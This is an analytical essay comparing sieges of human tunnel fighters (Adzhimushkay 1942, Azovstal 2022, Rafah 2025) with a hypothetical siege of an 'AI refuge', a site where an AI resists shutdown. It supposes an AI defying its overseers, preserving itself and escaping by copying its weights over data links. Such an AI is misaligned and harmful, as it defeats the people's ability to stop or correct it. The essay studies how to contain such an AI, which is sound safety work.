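# How besieging an AI refuge would differ from besieging human tunnel fighters

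## What a siege does, and what an AI refuge would be

In a siege, one force surrounds another, cuts it off from supplies and reinforcements, and waits until the people inside run short of something they need. The besieger may also shell or storm the place, but the waiting distinguishes a siege from an ordinary attack. Fighters in caves, quarries, bunkers and tunnels have often faced sieges because they are hard to reach with bombs, and attacking on foot through dark passages gets many people killed.

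An AI refuge is a hypothetical defended site where an artificial intelligence uses the computers against the will of the people trying to shut it down. No AI has ever held such a site, so all the evidence about how a siege would go is indirect. It comes from sieges of people, raids and strikes on ordinary data centres, engineering records and tests of AI models. The idea still has a practical side. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, plans for cases in which an AI operates outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly. His first step is to go after the infrastructure the AI depends on, as a besieger would.

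### Isolation plus time

International law does not define a siege. In *Sieges, the Law and Protecting Civilians*, a briefing for the London policy institute Chatham House, Gillard (2019) describes its essential element as isolating enemy forces from reinforcements and supplies. The cordon around them need not be complete, as long as the besieger controls what goes in and out. At a computing site, that would have to include data as well as people and goods. Besiegers usually bombard the enemy too, though Gillard notes that those who only want to hold the enemy in place may not need to.

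A siege weakens defenders over time. A garrison with full cisterns and a year's food is as strong the morning after it is surrounded as it was the evening before, but its stores then run down and nobody replaces its sick and wounded. *Trapped in conflict* (2024), by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), lists the usual ends of historical sieges as capitulation, assault and bombardment, or death from hunger and disease. The besieger is under time pressure too, because troops in the cordon are unavailable elsewhere, so a siege is largely a bet on which side can hold out longer.

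A besieger has seven main tactics against people underground: surrounding them, cutting off supplies, using smoke or flooding, sealing the entrances, bombarding the tunnels, assaulting them, and offering terms.

*Subterranean Operations* (2019), the US Army's manual for brigades and smaller units, teaches commanders to set the cordon in two rings. The outer ring keeps off a relieving force, and the inner one stops people from slipping out through exits the attackers may not have found. The attackers then deny supplies by targeting what the manual calls "umbilicals (external life support)". Staff officers mark on their maps whether a facility has ventilation, electrical power, running water, sewerage and communications, any of which a besieger might cut.

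Smoke and water can make an enclosed space dangerous to the people in it. *FM 3-06.11*, a US Army field manual, advises that it may be easier to seal off the access routes and smoke out anyone hiding below than to go in. Smoke displaces oxygen in a tunnel, which makes protective masks useless because they filter air but do not supply it. *Fighting in the Unknown* (Meier, 2021), a study by a law-of-war adviser to the US Army writing in a personal capacity, reports that Israel and Egypt have both flooded tunnels under their borders. Meier doubts that flooding would work against a large command centre or a subway. Flooding takes a great deal of water and can collapse the ground and whatever stands on it.

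To seal a facility, engineers collapse its entrances with explosives, bury them or weld steel across them. Sealing fails if the engineers miss an exit or the defenders dig a new one. Bombing works less well against deep facilities. The Army counts a facility as deep if it has more than twenty metres of rock and soil above it, and most purpose-built military sites do. Attackers also need to know who is inside before they bomb. In February 1991 the United States hit a hardened bunker in Baghdad with two laser-guided bombs, believing it to be a command post, and killed about 408 civilians who were sheltering there.

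Assault is the most demanding tactic. The Army gives its commanders five ways of dealing with an underground site, from bypassing it to clearing it room by room, and tells them to avoid going underground when they can. It makes an exception for sites that house something of critical importance, and its examples include command centres, national laboratories and "high-end technology development centers". At the best-protected of these, soldiers would meet blast doors that take repeated explosive charges and long work with cutting torches to breach. This difficulty is the reason for the last tactic, the call-out. Troops surround the site and, sometimes through a loudspeaker mounted on a robot, offer the people inside a chance to walk out before anyone goes in.

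### What the occupant would be made of

The occupant of an AI refuge is the AI that runs there, not any people on the site. Physically, a trained AI model is a file of numbers, called its weights, kept on ordinary storage drives. The file does nothing until a computer loads it into the fast memory of its accelerators, specialised chips (usually graphics processors, or GPUs) that do the arithmetic turning each input into an output. Accelerators use a lot of electricity and turn nearly all of it into heat, so the data hall, the room or cavern that holds the servers, needs cooling for as long as they run. The occupant receives information over a network link, which it can also use to send messages, instructions to other machines, or its own weights.

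A refuge may also have keepers, people who maintain, supply or guard the site for the occupant out of conviction, for pay or under threat. A refuge without keepers would need machines able to do the same work.

Gruetzemacher lists five kinds of infrastructure that an advanced AI depends on, including data centres and power. After drones struck three Amazon data centres in the Gulf on 1 March 2026, *Clouds of war* (2026), from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), described such sites and their computing power as enablers of AI-driven capabilities.

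If the besieger cuts the electricity and the site has no reserve, the accelerators stop at once. Their working memory empties, and the occupant loses any work it had not saved to storage. The drives keep their contents without power, so the occupant is suspended with its weights intact, and anyone who restores the power can start it again. There may also be copies of the occupant, which are the same weights stored or running on other machines. Anyone with the weights and suitable computers can run the model. If a copy exists elsewhere, the besieger could burn out the whole data hall without affecting it.

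### What runs out

The table sets the limits of a human garrison beside the nearest thing in a refuge.

| People underground | AI refuge |
|---|---|
| Air: foul or missing air kills soonest of all | Cooling: without it the accelerators overheat and shut down |
| Water: thirst kills within days | Nothing separate: some cooling systems consume water, others do not |
| Food: hunger weakens people over weeks | Power, from the grid, stored fuel or generation on site: without it the occupant stops at once but keeps its weights |
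| Wounds: the injured need medicine, nursing and evacuation | Hardware life: parts fail one after another, and replacing them takes spares and somebody or something to fit them |
| Morale: fear, exhaustion and despair can end a defence while stores remain | No true counterpart |
| Negotiation: people can accept terms to save their lives | A counterpart in form only: an AI can exchange messages, but what it would stand to gain or lose by surrender is an open matter |
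| No true counterpart: a fighter can send word out by radio or cable but cannot leave that way | Outside links: the occupant can act at a distance through them, and a copy can leave by them |

Two rows of the table apply to only one side. Some sieges have ended because the defenders' morale failed before their food ran out, but a besieger has no reason to expect this of an AI. An AI could also escape over a data link, which human fighters can't do, although they too rely on outside links for news and orders.

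The other pairings are only approximate. Power is like food in that a site can store it as fuel and ration it, and like air in how quickly its loss takes effect. But unlike a garrison that has starved or suffocated, a model that has been switched off can be restarted when power returns.

Some of the right-hand column also applies to people. The US Army's *Subterranean Operations: Israeli Defense Force Lessons from Gaza* describes how Hamas built electricity, ventilation and communications into its tunnels under Gaza, so a besieger who cuts power can make life hard for human defenders too. And if an AI refuge has human keepers, everything in the left-hand column applies to it, because the keepers breathe, eat and lose heart. Their limits may matter most if the AI cannot repair its own cooling pumps.

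### Stopped, or only suspended

The value of a siege tactic against an AI refuge depends on whether it stops the AI inside and, if so, whether it destroys the AI or only suspends it.

The second question hardly arises with people, because dead fighters do not resume the defence and the besieger has disarmed the ones who surrendered. With an AI it may be the harder of the two, and Gruetzemacher builds his response plan around it. Containment stops an AI from acting freely, but the AI may survive it. Neutralization makes sure that the contained AI cannot start again. He puts neutralization before any return to normal, because an AI that survives containment could act freely again if the besieger lifted it too early.

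Soldiers use nearly the same words for different things, which could cause trouble in an emergency. The US Army defines neutralizing an enemy as making it incapable of interfering with a particular operation, and the manual warns that the effect may be temporary. An officer who reported a data hall as neutralized might mean only that it could not interfere for now. In Army usage, containing an underground site means sealing it so that neither side can use it.

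Suspension also changes the effect of time. While the AI is running, time favours the besieger, much as it does against people, because fuel runs down and parts wear out. Once the power fails, further waiting achieves nothing except the slow ageing of the drives, because the stored weights need no supplies. The besieger still cannot safely leave, and must either send someone in to deal with the drives or guard them indefinitely.

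Historical sieges help answer the two questions only if we identify what each tactic acted on (lungs, thirst, a commander's judgement of the odds) and check whether anything in a refuge depends on the same thing. Smoke, for example, works by taking away oxygen, which the keepers need but the accelerators don't.

### The law that binds a besieger

Legal restraints shape most of these tactics when the besieged are human. Sieges are not in themselves unlawful, and Gillard writes that a besieger may attack and even starve enemy fighters. Henckaerts's *Study on customary international humanitarian law* (2005) lists customary rules that forbid poison and chemical weapons, and that forbid starving civilians or using tear gas as methods of warfare. American troops pumped tear gas into Viet Cong tunnels, which Meier thinks would be illegal today. A commander may not order that there be no survivors,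 and may not attack anyone who clearly expresses an intention to surrender. The legal scholar Daphné Richemond-Barak argues that trapping people in a tunnel can amount to ordering that there be no survivors. Meier disagrees if the commander gave them a chance to surrender, before or during the flooding, and they did not take it. On his reading, offering terms is a legal safeguard as well as a tactic.

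Lawyers disagree about how far the ban on starving civilians extends in a siege. Some hold that it covers only deliberate starvation, others that a besieger must also answer for foreseeable hunger. In *The protection of the civilian population during sieges*, the ICRC takes the strict view that both sides must let civilians leave and that the besieger must let relief through to those who stay. Deliberate starvation of civilians is a war crime under the statute of the International Criminal Court. According to *The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law*, member states extended the crime in 2019 to conflicts that are not between states.

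All of these rules protect people. A program is not a person, so cutting its power does not count as starvation, and flooding an empty data hall does not count as denying quarter. If the site holds only machines, the remaining limits come from the law on objects. In wartime an attacker may strike a building only if it contributes effectively to military action and its loss offers a definite military advantage, and the expected harm to civilians must not be excessive. Under the dominant legal view, the whole of a data centre can become a target once it meets that test, the legal scholar Castellanos-Jankiewicz told The Intercept (2026). Civilians nearby are still protected. If a refuge shares a town's water supply, the ICRC's position would bar a besieger from cutting it off where that could be expected to leave the townspeople without enough to drink.

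If people are on the site, the rest of the rules apply again to protect them. Keepers who fight are lawful targets until they surrender or are too badly hurt to continue. Technicians who take no part in the fighting remain civilians, even if the occupant or the other keepers hold them there as a shield, and the besieger keeps all its duties towards them.

All this assumes an armed conflict. According to Just Security, a law journal, the law of armed conflict unquestionably governed the Gulf strikes, which came in the middle of a war. But besieging a refuge that no state or armed group defends might not count as armed conflict. Human rights law would then apply, as it does to a smugglers' tunnel in peacetime. Meier says that law allows lethal force only in self-defence and as a last resort. Police could still cut the power, but they could not treat the keepers as enemy soldiers.

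## The Adzhimushkay quarries in 1942, where air and water ran short

Between May and October 1942 the German army used all seven siege tactics on a single garrison at Adzhimushkay, a mining village five kilometres from Kerch, at the eastern end of Crimea. More than a century of limestone quarrying had left a maze of tunnels there. The Germans attacked the Kerch peninsula on 8 May and took the city on the 16th. A Soviet rearguard held them back while some 120,000 soldiers escaped across the strait. The German advance then cut off the rearguard, which went underground with townspeople, including women and children, and stragglers from other units.

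The usual figure for the garrison is 13,000, with about 10,000 people in the larger Central quarries and 3,000 in the Small quarries nearby. TracesOfWar's *Museum Defence Adzhimushkayskie Quarry* also gives 13,000, but Gavin's *Is Putin using chemical weapons in Ukraine?* gives 10,000 soldiers, and the highest estimates reach 15,000. Survivor counts also differ. *Незламність українського народу під час оборони Аджимушкайських каменярень*, a Ukrainian student paper by Akimenko (Акіменко), reports 48 people alive after 170 days. Other sources give up to 300, and subtracting TracesOfWar's count of 12,592 Soviet dead from its garrison of 13,000 would leave about 400.

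Much of the story depends on survivors' memories. In *Ярославская военная авиационная школа стрелков-бомбардиров*, Ermakov (Ермаков, 2022) traces the cadets of a Soviet air force school, some of whom fought in the quarries. He found that veterans writing thirty to sixty years later contradicted one another, and that several repeated mistakes from one cadet's 1974 memoir. Agreement between survivors is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. The Germans captured that cadet in July, so people were leaving the garrison as prisoners well before the end, and the gap between 13,000 and 48 may include prisoners as well as the dead. Ermakov trusts the work of the military historian Vsevolod Abramov, which is also Akimenko's source.

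### Water, food and gas

Nobody had prepared the quarries for a siege, and all the wells lay outside. At first soldiers ran out to them under fire, and some died on every trip. The Germans then blocked the wells with wrecked equipment and the bodies of Soviet soldiers. Underground, special teams searched the limestone for damp patches and sucked the water out through telephone cable. One person could collect up to 0.8 litres in two hours. A political officer ran a water service that strictly accounted for every flask and shared the water out among the wounded.

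The defenders got more water by digging. At the end of May, according to Akimenko, those in the Central quarries cut horizontal tunnels to the blocked wells and reached the water from below, which made life considerably easier. They also dug a well inside the quarry. *Аджимушкайские каменоломни*, a page for cave visitors, says they used grenades to dig it and gives its depth as 14 metres; another account says it was more than 16. The travel site Geomerid says the well was dug a few months into the siege and solved the water problem, after which food became the main shortage.

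Most of the food came from a military trading depot that happened to be in the Central quarries. A cavalry unit joined the garrison in late May, and the defenders slaughtered its horses at once, ate the meat and buried the bones, hides and hooves in distant galleries. By the end of June they were digging up the half-rotten remains to make soup. Bread ran out in July. By September the daily ration was 150 grams of sugar and 20 grams of soup, perhaps 600 kilocalories, about a quarter of what an adult needs.

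The Germans ringed the quarries with barbed wire, shelled and bombed them, and called on the garrison every day to surrender. When direct attacks achieved little, they drove smoke and gas into the galleries. Akimenko dates the first such attack to 25 May. Outdoor Ukraine's *Adjimushkay quarries* puts it a day earlier and reports several thousand deaths in it. Military Review's *Crimean fortress does not surrender to the enemy* gives about 800 dead on the first day, and Geomerid gives only hundreds over several attacks. All three are popular accounts, and we can safely conclude from them only that gas or smoke killed hundreds.

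The substance the Germans pumped in is also disputed. General Hermann Ochsner, head of their chemical troops, proposed using an irritant gas to drive people out of such hiding places, and his superiors refused. But the diary entry that historians cite for this dates from 13 June, nearly three weeks after the first attack, so it does not settle whether gas had already been used. Survivors testified that it was gas. In 1973 searchers found two half-burnt smoke bombs and a grenade casing, but after thirty years they could not prove that these had held poison. The Soviet government never made a formal accusation.

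Ordinary smoke can suffocate people in a closed gallery, so the deaths alone do not prove that the Germans used a chemical weapon. Military Review reports that after the first attack, the Germans repeated the attacks almost daily, starting at ten in the morning and continuing for six to eight hours. The later attacks were much less effective because the defenders wore gas masks and built shelters in remote dead-end galleries that the fumes hardly reached. If the masks did help, the fumes contained something that a filter could catch, so lack of oxygen was not the only danger.

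The garrison also broke out on the night of 8 July and overran the German troops in the village, though its commander, Colonel Pavel Yagunov, died in the attempt. In late September the Germans set off a series of large explosions at the entrances, and organised resistance practically stopped. The Germans entered on 30 October and captured the exhausted survivors. Gavin adds that the Germans had flooded the complex, which other accounts do not mention.

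Air and water were the most urgent shortages, but the defenders partly solved both within weeks, and neither ended the siege. The defenders held out until hunger had worn them down and the explosions had broken up what remained of their organisation.

Fort Vaux, a French fort near Verdun, shows what happens when a garrison cannot find more water. German troops attacked it on 2 June 1916 and were soon on its roof, while the French under Major Sylvain-Eugène Raynal fought from barricades in the corridors below. Shells from 420-millimetre howitzers had wrecked the superstructure but left the deep galleries intact. Raynal asked for relief by carrier pigeon until he had no pigeons left. When he surrendered on 7 June, his men had been without water for three days. The French retook the fort that November, and their engineers then quadrupled its water reserve and dug long galleries to the rear.

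### The human budget of air and water

People in a sealed space poison their air before they use up its oxygen. An adult breathes out about 0.02 cubic metres of carbon dioxide an hour. If 1,000 people shelter in 50,000 cubic metres of sealed space, they add 20 cubic metres an hour, which raises the concentration by about 0.04 percentage points. The time to reach 3% is the volume of gas that would make up 3% of the space, divided by the rate at which people produce it:

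0.03 × 50,000 ÷ (1,000 × 0.02) = 75 hours, or about three days.

People breathe hard and get headaches when carbon dioxide reaches 3% of the air, and they lose consciousness somewhere near 10%. The time a sealed space takes to reach 3% depends only on the volume per person, and each cubic metre per person adds an hour and a half.

The same calculation shows that fresh air must have been getting into the Adzhimushkay quarries throughout the siege. The surviving passages of the Central quarries are about 8.8 kilometres long, four to seven metres wide and mostly around two metres high. Their volume is roughly 100,000 cubic metres, or 10 cubic metres for each of the 10,000 people. Without fresh air, carbon dioxide would have reached 3% in about fifteen hours. More passages were open in 1942 than now, but even with five times the volume, it would have reached that level in about three days.

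The German explosions may have let air into the quarries. The rock above the Central quarries is only nine or ten metres thick, half of what the US Army counts as deep, and most of today's entrances are places where the roof fell in. A charge that closes a tunnel in shallow rock can open a hole beside it.

The gas shelters also make sense on these figures. Each person needed a little over five cubic metres of air, about the space inside a delivery van, to stay in a closed gallery through an eight-hour attack without the carbon dioxide rising above 3%. The occupants then had to air the shelter before the next morning.

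An adult in a cool place needs two to three litres of water a day, including water in food, and more with fever, wounds or heavy work. At 2.5 litres each, 13,000 people needed 32,500 litres a day. One person sucking water from the walls for ten hours could collect four litres at most, enough for one or two people including the collector. That could keep some of the wounded alive but could not supply the garrison, which is why the tunnels to the wells mattered so much.

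### The same tactics against a machine

Smoke, gas and thirst would not harm the occupant of an AI refuge, because its hardware does not breathe or drink. Soot might foul the fans and circuit boards, but that damage would be slow and far less serious than the hundreds of deaths at Adzhimushkay. Blocking the wells would matter only if the cooling system used up water. Even then, water too foul to drink could still carry heat until it clogged the pipes.

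Closing the air shafts is different, because engines use oxygen. A one-megawatt diesel generator, enough for a small data hall, burns about 250 litres of fuel an hour and emits as much carbon dioxide as 18,000 people. If it drew its air from the same 50,000 cubic metres, it would remove about one percentage point of oxygen every hour. Air is normally 21% oxygen, so the engine would lose power within hours and eventually stall, whereas the 1,000 people would have had three days.

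Blocked shafts also trap heat. Many data halls are cooled by blowing outside air through the building or by moving the heat to fans on the surface, and without cooling a busy hall can overheat in minutes. Servers usually shut down before the heat destroys them, so the AI would only be suspended until somebody reopened the shafts.

The effect of closing the air shafts therefore depends on how the site is built. A refuge that draws its power through a cable and sends its heat into a lake or groundwater could run with every shaft closed, so the besieger would have to cut the cable or the cooling loop to stop it. The besieger would need to know where the power comes from and where the heat goes before using explosives on the shafts.

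Collapsing the entrances would also have less effect on an AI refuge. The September explosions at Adzhimushkay hit people who were already starving and depended on one another. Servers in an empty hall would keep running for as long as their power and cooling lasted. The rubble would block maintenance workers and spare parts, but it would also block the besieger from reaching the drives.

A force besieging an AI refuge would have one clear advantage over the Germans of 1942. The garrison survived the loss of its wells and the first gas attack by digging, building and improvising, which required physical labor. An AI without human keepers, or machines able to do their work, could not clear a blocked shaft or dig for water. It would have to manage with whatever the site contained when the siege began.

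Keepers would restore some of that ability, but a refuge might have very few of them, and a small crew would need much less air and water. Twenty people in 50,000 cubic metres would take about five months to raise the carbon dioxide to 3%. For a siege as long as the one at Adzhimushkay, they would need about 10,000 litres of drinking water, which fits in a tank little more than two metres each way. Thirst and stale air would therefore take much longer to affect twenty people who had prepared than they did to affect the 13,000 at Adzhimushkay.

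If the generator shared the keepers' air, those five months would be far shorter. Its exhaust contains carbon monoxide as well as carbon dioxide, and in a sealed hall it could kill them long before their own breathing did. To survive, they would have to switch the generator off, which would also shut down the AI unless the refuge had another source of power.

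## Azovstal in 2022 and Rafah in 2025, one surrender and one failed negotiation

In May 2022, Russian forces had about 2,500 Ukrainian fighters trapped beneath the Azovstal steelworks in Mariupol. The fighters surrendered when their own high command ordered them to. In the autumn of 2025, Israeli forces surrounded a much smaller group of Hamas fighters in tunnels under Rafah, in the southern Gaza Strip. Negotiators spent weeks looking for terms on which those fighters could come out, but found none that both sides would accept.

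### The steelworks and its stores

Azovstal covers 11 square kilometres and has water on three sides. In Soviet times it had 36 bomb shelters with room for 12,000 people. The plant's director believed five of them could withstand a nuclear strike, according to Holod, an independent Russian news site. Tunnels eight metres down run from one end of the plant to the other. *The place of my death and my life* (Farrell, 2022) puts the combined length of the tunnels and shelters at more than 25 kilometres.

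Unlike the quarries, the plant had stores of food and water. Its managers began restoring the shelters after war broke out in nearby Donbas in 2014, and they added more supplies a week before the full Russian invasion of 24 February 2022. They expected a short fight and invited employees to bring their families. The stores could feed thousands of people for several weeks, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Last stand at Azovstal* (2022), a reconstruction by New York Times reporters. The managers did not know that the army also planned to use the plant, and by early March soldiers and civilians were living off the same supplies. Roughly 3,000 fighters held the plant and kept as many as 12,000 Russian troops busy.

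Ukraine tried to break the siege by land. Ukrainska Pravda's *An Island of Hope*, which relies on officials who spoke off the record, describes a relief force that expected more than 80 armoured vehicles and received fewer than 20. The force advanced 10 to 15 kilometres and turned back. In April a battalion of marines inside the city surrendered, and their brigade commander then tried to break out without warning the other units. After that, Ukraine had too few troops inside or outside the city to open a route.

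Helicopters worked better for a while. On 21 March, two Mi-8 transports flew in about six metres above the ground. Their crews unloaded missiles and a Starlink satellite internet terminal in twenty minutes and left with eight or nine wounded men. Over seven missions, 16 helicopters brought ammunition, medicine, food and, once, 72 fresh fighters, and evacuated 85 badly wounded soldiers.

Accounts differ on when the flights stopped. The head of Ukrainian military intelligence told the New York Times that they ended after 7 April, when Russian fire hit one helicopter and then brought down another that had gone to look for survivors. Ukrainska Pravda dates the last mission to late April or early May. The garrison therefore spent between two and six weeks without resupply before it surrendered.

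### Hunger, thirst and wounds

In one shelter, 43 people lived mainly on a daily soup made from two ration packs, with one potato and four pieces of pasta per bucket. By late April the adults in another shelter ate once a day, usually canned meat thinned with water, while the 14 children ate twice if they were lucky. Civilians collected rainwater under shellfire. The fighters drained water from radiators, and Ukrainska Pravda reports that several of them shared one cup a day. People can't survive long on so little water, so the figure probably describes the worst days or leaves out the water in their soup.

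The most serious shortage was of medical supplies. Surgeons amputated limbs without enough anaesthetic, and once the antibiotics ran out, even small wounds could kill. In late April or early May, a Russian strike hit the field hospital and brought its ceiling down on patients and staff. In The Kyiv Independent's *‘No one saw surrender as an option’* (2025), Artem Dubyna, a press officer in the Azov Regiment, recalls being shot through the neck by a sniper. The medics had no blood or fluids to give him, and he was in a coma for three days before recovering on his own.

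Soldiers told Ukrainska Pravda that up to 30 people died each day in the last days before the surrender. At 30 deaths a day, all 2,449 people who came out would have died in less than twelve weeks. Helicopters rescued 85 wounded over the whole siege, about as many people as would die in three days at that rate.

The wounded also limited the garrison's options, because only fit fighters could have joined a breakout and the commanders would not leave the others behind. A Ukrainian intelligence officer compared the Russians to a sniper who wounds one soldier and then shoots whoever comes to help, because each new casualty put pressure on Kyiv to send a relief force that would probably have failed. But a source close to the negotiations told Ukrainska Pravda that the garrison still had weapons and was ready to go on. The shortages made waiting very harmful, but they did not force the garrison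 to surrender on the day it did.

### The order from Kyiv

The civilians left first. On 21 April the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, publicly called off the storming of the plant to spare his soldiers, although the bombardment continued. Five days later the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, went to Moscow, and Putin agreed in principle to let civilians leave. UN and Red Cross staff met the first group outside the plant on 30 April, and the last civilians were out by 7 May. Russian officials searched and interrogated the evacuees on the way and took some off the buses.

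Talks about the soldiers had begun in March, when Ukraine asked Turkey to collect the garrison by ship and keep the unhurt men in Turkey until the war ended. According to the Ukrainian delegation, Putin considered this seriously and then refused. In April a Ukrainian negotiator reached an agreement that would send the wounded to a hospital and the rest straight to a prisoner exchange. The head of Russia's security service would come to Mariupol as guarantor. The commanders in the plant turned it down because they thought surrender would mean death, and Kyiv did not overrule them. In early May Switzerland made an offer similar to the Turkish plan, without success.

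The two countries' military intelligence services then took over. On 9 May the Russians collected the garrison's commanders from the plant in armoured vehicles, drove them to the Russian headquarters, and brought them back a few hours later. The fighting then resumed. The commanders had agreed to terms under which Russia would keep the fighters alive, not torture them, and hold them together and apart from other prisoners while the two sides prepared an exchange. A Russian general later checked the list of names. The prisoners could keep one Starlink terminal.

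On 16 May Kyiv ordered the garrison to save its own lives. Dubyna says that nobody had considered surrender until then, but that the men accepted the order calmly because it came from the commander-in-chief. A sergeant named Ruslan, who lost a leg that day and woke from surgery among Russian soldiers, told the New York Times that he would never have surrendered given the choice. The order therefore led men to surrender who would have refused if each had decided for himself. By 20 May the men had handed their weapons to their own officers and walked out.

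It is not entirely clear why terms that failed in April worked in May. By then the civilians were gone, the death rate was terrible, and the commanders had negotiated with the Russians face to face. Ukrainian officials also credited rivalry among the Russian services, foreign pressure, and a threat by President Volodymyr Zelensky to leave the peace talks if the defenders were killed. These explanations all come from the Ukrainian side, and some of the officials were praising their own work.

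Russia kept only part of the agreement. Its guards confiscated the Starlink terminal at once. A prisoner exchange on 29 June freed 144 Ukrainians, 95 of whom had defended Azovstal, but in July an explosion at the Olenivka prison killed 54 prisoners. Dubyna spent two and a half years in captivity and describes beatings and electric shocks. The Kyiv Independent reports that about 850 members of his unit were still in Russian prisons in May 2025.

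### The men under Rafah

The Gaza ceasefire of 10 October 2025 left Israeli troops behind a boundary called the Yellow Line, which runs through Rafah. The Media Line's *Hamas Fighters Trapped in Rafah Tunnels* (2025) explains that some Hamas fighters were underground on the Israeli side when the ceasefire took effect. Israeli soldiers now patrolled the ground around their usual exits.

Israeli and American officials said there were about 200 of them. A Hamas member put the number at 60 to 80 in an AFP report published by the Nigerian newspaper Vanguard. The figures may conflict less than they seem to, because the Hamas estimate dates from late November, and Israeli forces had killed more than 20 fighters and captured at least 14 in the previous week alone.

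Unnamed sources quoted in *Scores of Hamas fighters escape from tunnels in Israeli-held part of Gaza* (Hendawi, 2025) said the men were short of food, water and ammunition, and that some had died of their wounds. One prisoner told Israeli interrogators that he had been underground with a battalion commander, about 30 other men and 10 bodies. He said those who tried to leave were looking for food and water, according to Ynet's *Surrounded and out of supplies*. A prisoner's statements relayed by his captors are weak evidence, but these match what the other side's sources described.

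Mediators and governments put forward at least four ways out:

- In early November Egypt proposed that the men give it their weapons and the details of the tunnels in return for safe passage to other parts of Gaza. L'Orient Today's *Hamas says fighters holed up in Rafah will not surrender* (2025) reports that the US envoy Steve Witkoff called such a deal a test for disarming Hamas across the territory.
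- On 11 November Israeli media reported that Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu and Jared Kushner, another American envoy, had agreed to deport about 200 fighters, as Daily Sabah's *Netanyahu, Kushner agree on plan to remove 200 Hamas fighters in Rafah* (2025) relates. No country would take them, according to Ynet's *Netanyahu, Kushner strike deal to expel Hamas terrorists from Rafah*, and Netanyahu's office said he had promised the Americans nothing.
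- Later that month Israel offered prison first and then a move to Hamas-run Gaza, provided the men disarmed and renounced terrorism.
- Hamas offered to have the men leave Gaza and live in exile. Israel rejected this and demanded unconditional surrender.

*The fate of dozens of trapped Hamas fighters* (Morris, Soroka and Mahfouz, 2025) reported that Washington pressed Netanyahu to allow safe passage. But Netanyahu was under pressure at home to refuse. KEYT, an American television station, quoted a former defence minister who wanted the men to face prison or death. Hamas did not want to give Israel pictures of its fighters surrendering, and its armed wing said publicly that surrender was not in its vocabulary. Exile was also difficult for the mediators, because Egypt opposed it and some sources said the trapped men would not accept it.

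The fighters may never have received the Israeli offer. It went through mediators to Hamas leaders outside the combat zone, and Israeli bombing had badly damaged the tunnels. The Media Line's *Israeli Official Says Hamas Members in Rafah Tunnel Were Offered Option* reports that Israeli analysts could not tell whether the fighters had rejected the offer or never clearly heard it. According to another report, Hamas did regain some contact with them. Either way, Hamas's leaders could more easily refuse terms for the fighters than order them out.

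Cyprus Mail's *Israel says it killed around 40 Hamas militants trapped in Gaza tunnels* (2025) reports that the talks had faltered by 4 December, when the Israeli military said it had killed around 40 of the trapped fighters, at least three of them local commanders. It also reports that others had come out and either died fighting or surrendered. Avaz, a Bosnian newspaper, ran the same report and credited it to Reuters.

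A day earlier, Hendawi had published a very different account. His unnamed sources said that 200 to 300 men had escaped within a week, some by bribing Israeli-backed militiamen and others through tunnels that Hamas had repaired. That would be at least as many men as the officials believed had been there. Neither Hamas nor Israel confirmed the escapes.

Some men were still underground in early 2026. Eight came out on 30 January 2026. Israeli forces killed three and captured a commander, and four escaped, according to The Jerusalem Post. L'Orient Today's *Israel says it killed 4 militants exiting tunnel in Gaza's Rafah* (2026) reports that four more emerged on 9 February and died attacking Israeli troops. If they belonged to the original group, they had held out for four months. The published figures do not account for all 200 men.

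### Why only one garrison accepted terms

Hunger and untreated wounds made it harder to hold out in both places, but only Azovstal had somebody who could accept terms for everyone inside. Kyiv's orders reached the plant over a satellite link, and the soldiers obeyed them. The soldiers also had some reason to think Russia would let them live, since it had just let the civilians go and wanted its own prisoners back. Their trust proved partly misplaced, but it lasted until they had left the plant. At Rafah, it was doubtful whether Hamas's leaders outside could reach the men. Those leaders refused to surrender, and Israel rejected their offer to have the men go into exile.

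Continuing the siege was also a greater burden for Russia than for Israel. Russia had thousands of soldiers at Azovstal whom it needed elsewhere. Israel already held the ground above Rafah and could watch the exits with cameras and aircraft until the fighters came up for food. Israel had so little to gain from a deal that it might have refused one even if Hamas had been able to deliver it. We can't tell from two sieges which of these differences mattered most.

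### A garrison with no wounded

If shelling destroyed a tenth of an AI refuge's accelerators, the occupant would lose computing power, but the broken machines would not need care and the others could keep running. A besieger therefore could not wear down the occupant by filling its hospital, as the Russians did to the Azovstal garrison. Casualties would put pressure only on keepers, or on a government or company that cared about them.

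When the civilians left Azovstal, the garrison had fewer people to feed and protect, but if technicians left an AI refuge, the AI would lose the people who repaired its pumps and replaced its parts. The besieger would therefore have a practical reason, as well as a legal one, to offer safe passage early and honour it.

An AI refuge that ran on diesel would be harder to supply by air than soldiers. A one-megawatt generator burns about five tonnes of fuel a day, and an Mi-8 carries about four tonnes at most. The 16 helicopters that flew to Azovstal, carrying only fuel, could have kept such a generator running for less than two weeks. The besieger would also have to stop items small enough for one person to carry. A single satellite terminal restored the steelworks' contact with the outside world, and Farrell reports that the connection survived Russian attempts to jam it. The besieger would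 have to watch for bribery among its own guards too, which is how some of the Rafah fighters escaped if Hendawi's sources are right.

The order from Kyiv has no obvious counterpart in a siege of an AI refuge. An AI already defying the people trying to shut it down may not recognise anyone's authority to call off the defence. Its human keepers might still obey an employer, a commander or a government, but the besieger would need a way to talk to them that the AI could not use to send data out, such as a loudspeaker at the gate. If the besieger cut every link without providing such a channel, it could be left unsure whether anyone had heard its offer, as the Israelis were at Rafah.

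### Thirty thousand cubic metres of concrete

In 2026 the Israeli military announced that it had sealed a large Hamas tunnel system near Rafah's border with Egypt. According to military figures in JNS's *Israeli forces seal Hamas tunnel used to hold Hadar Goldin*, the system had more than 16 kilometres of tunnel and about 80 rooms, and engineers poured over 30,000 cubic metres of concrete into it in three months. The report does not connect this system with the trapped fighters. A later military account, in The Jerusalem Post's *A year later, IDF reveals how it brought Hadar Goldin home*, gives the length only as more than 10 kilometres.

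Spread over 16 kilometres of tunnel, 30,000 cubic metres of concrete is about 1.9 cubic metres per metre. That would fill a passage one metre wide and 1.9 metres high, leaving none for the rooms. A mixer truck carries about eight cubic metres, so the job would have taken some 3,750 truckloads, or about 40 a day for three months, which only a besieger in firm control of the surface could deliver.

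Blocking a few points takes much less concrete but may not last. In January 2026 Ynet's *Hamas rebuilds as Gaza ceasefire deal enters next phase, IDF warns* described a dispute inside the Israeli army over whether its engineers had put tunnels out of use by sealing parts of them or blowing up key junctions. Hamas had learned to restore damaged tunnels and struggled to rebuild only where Israeli troops stayed.

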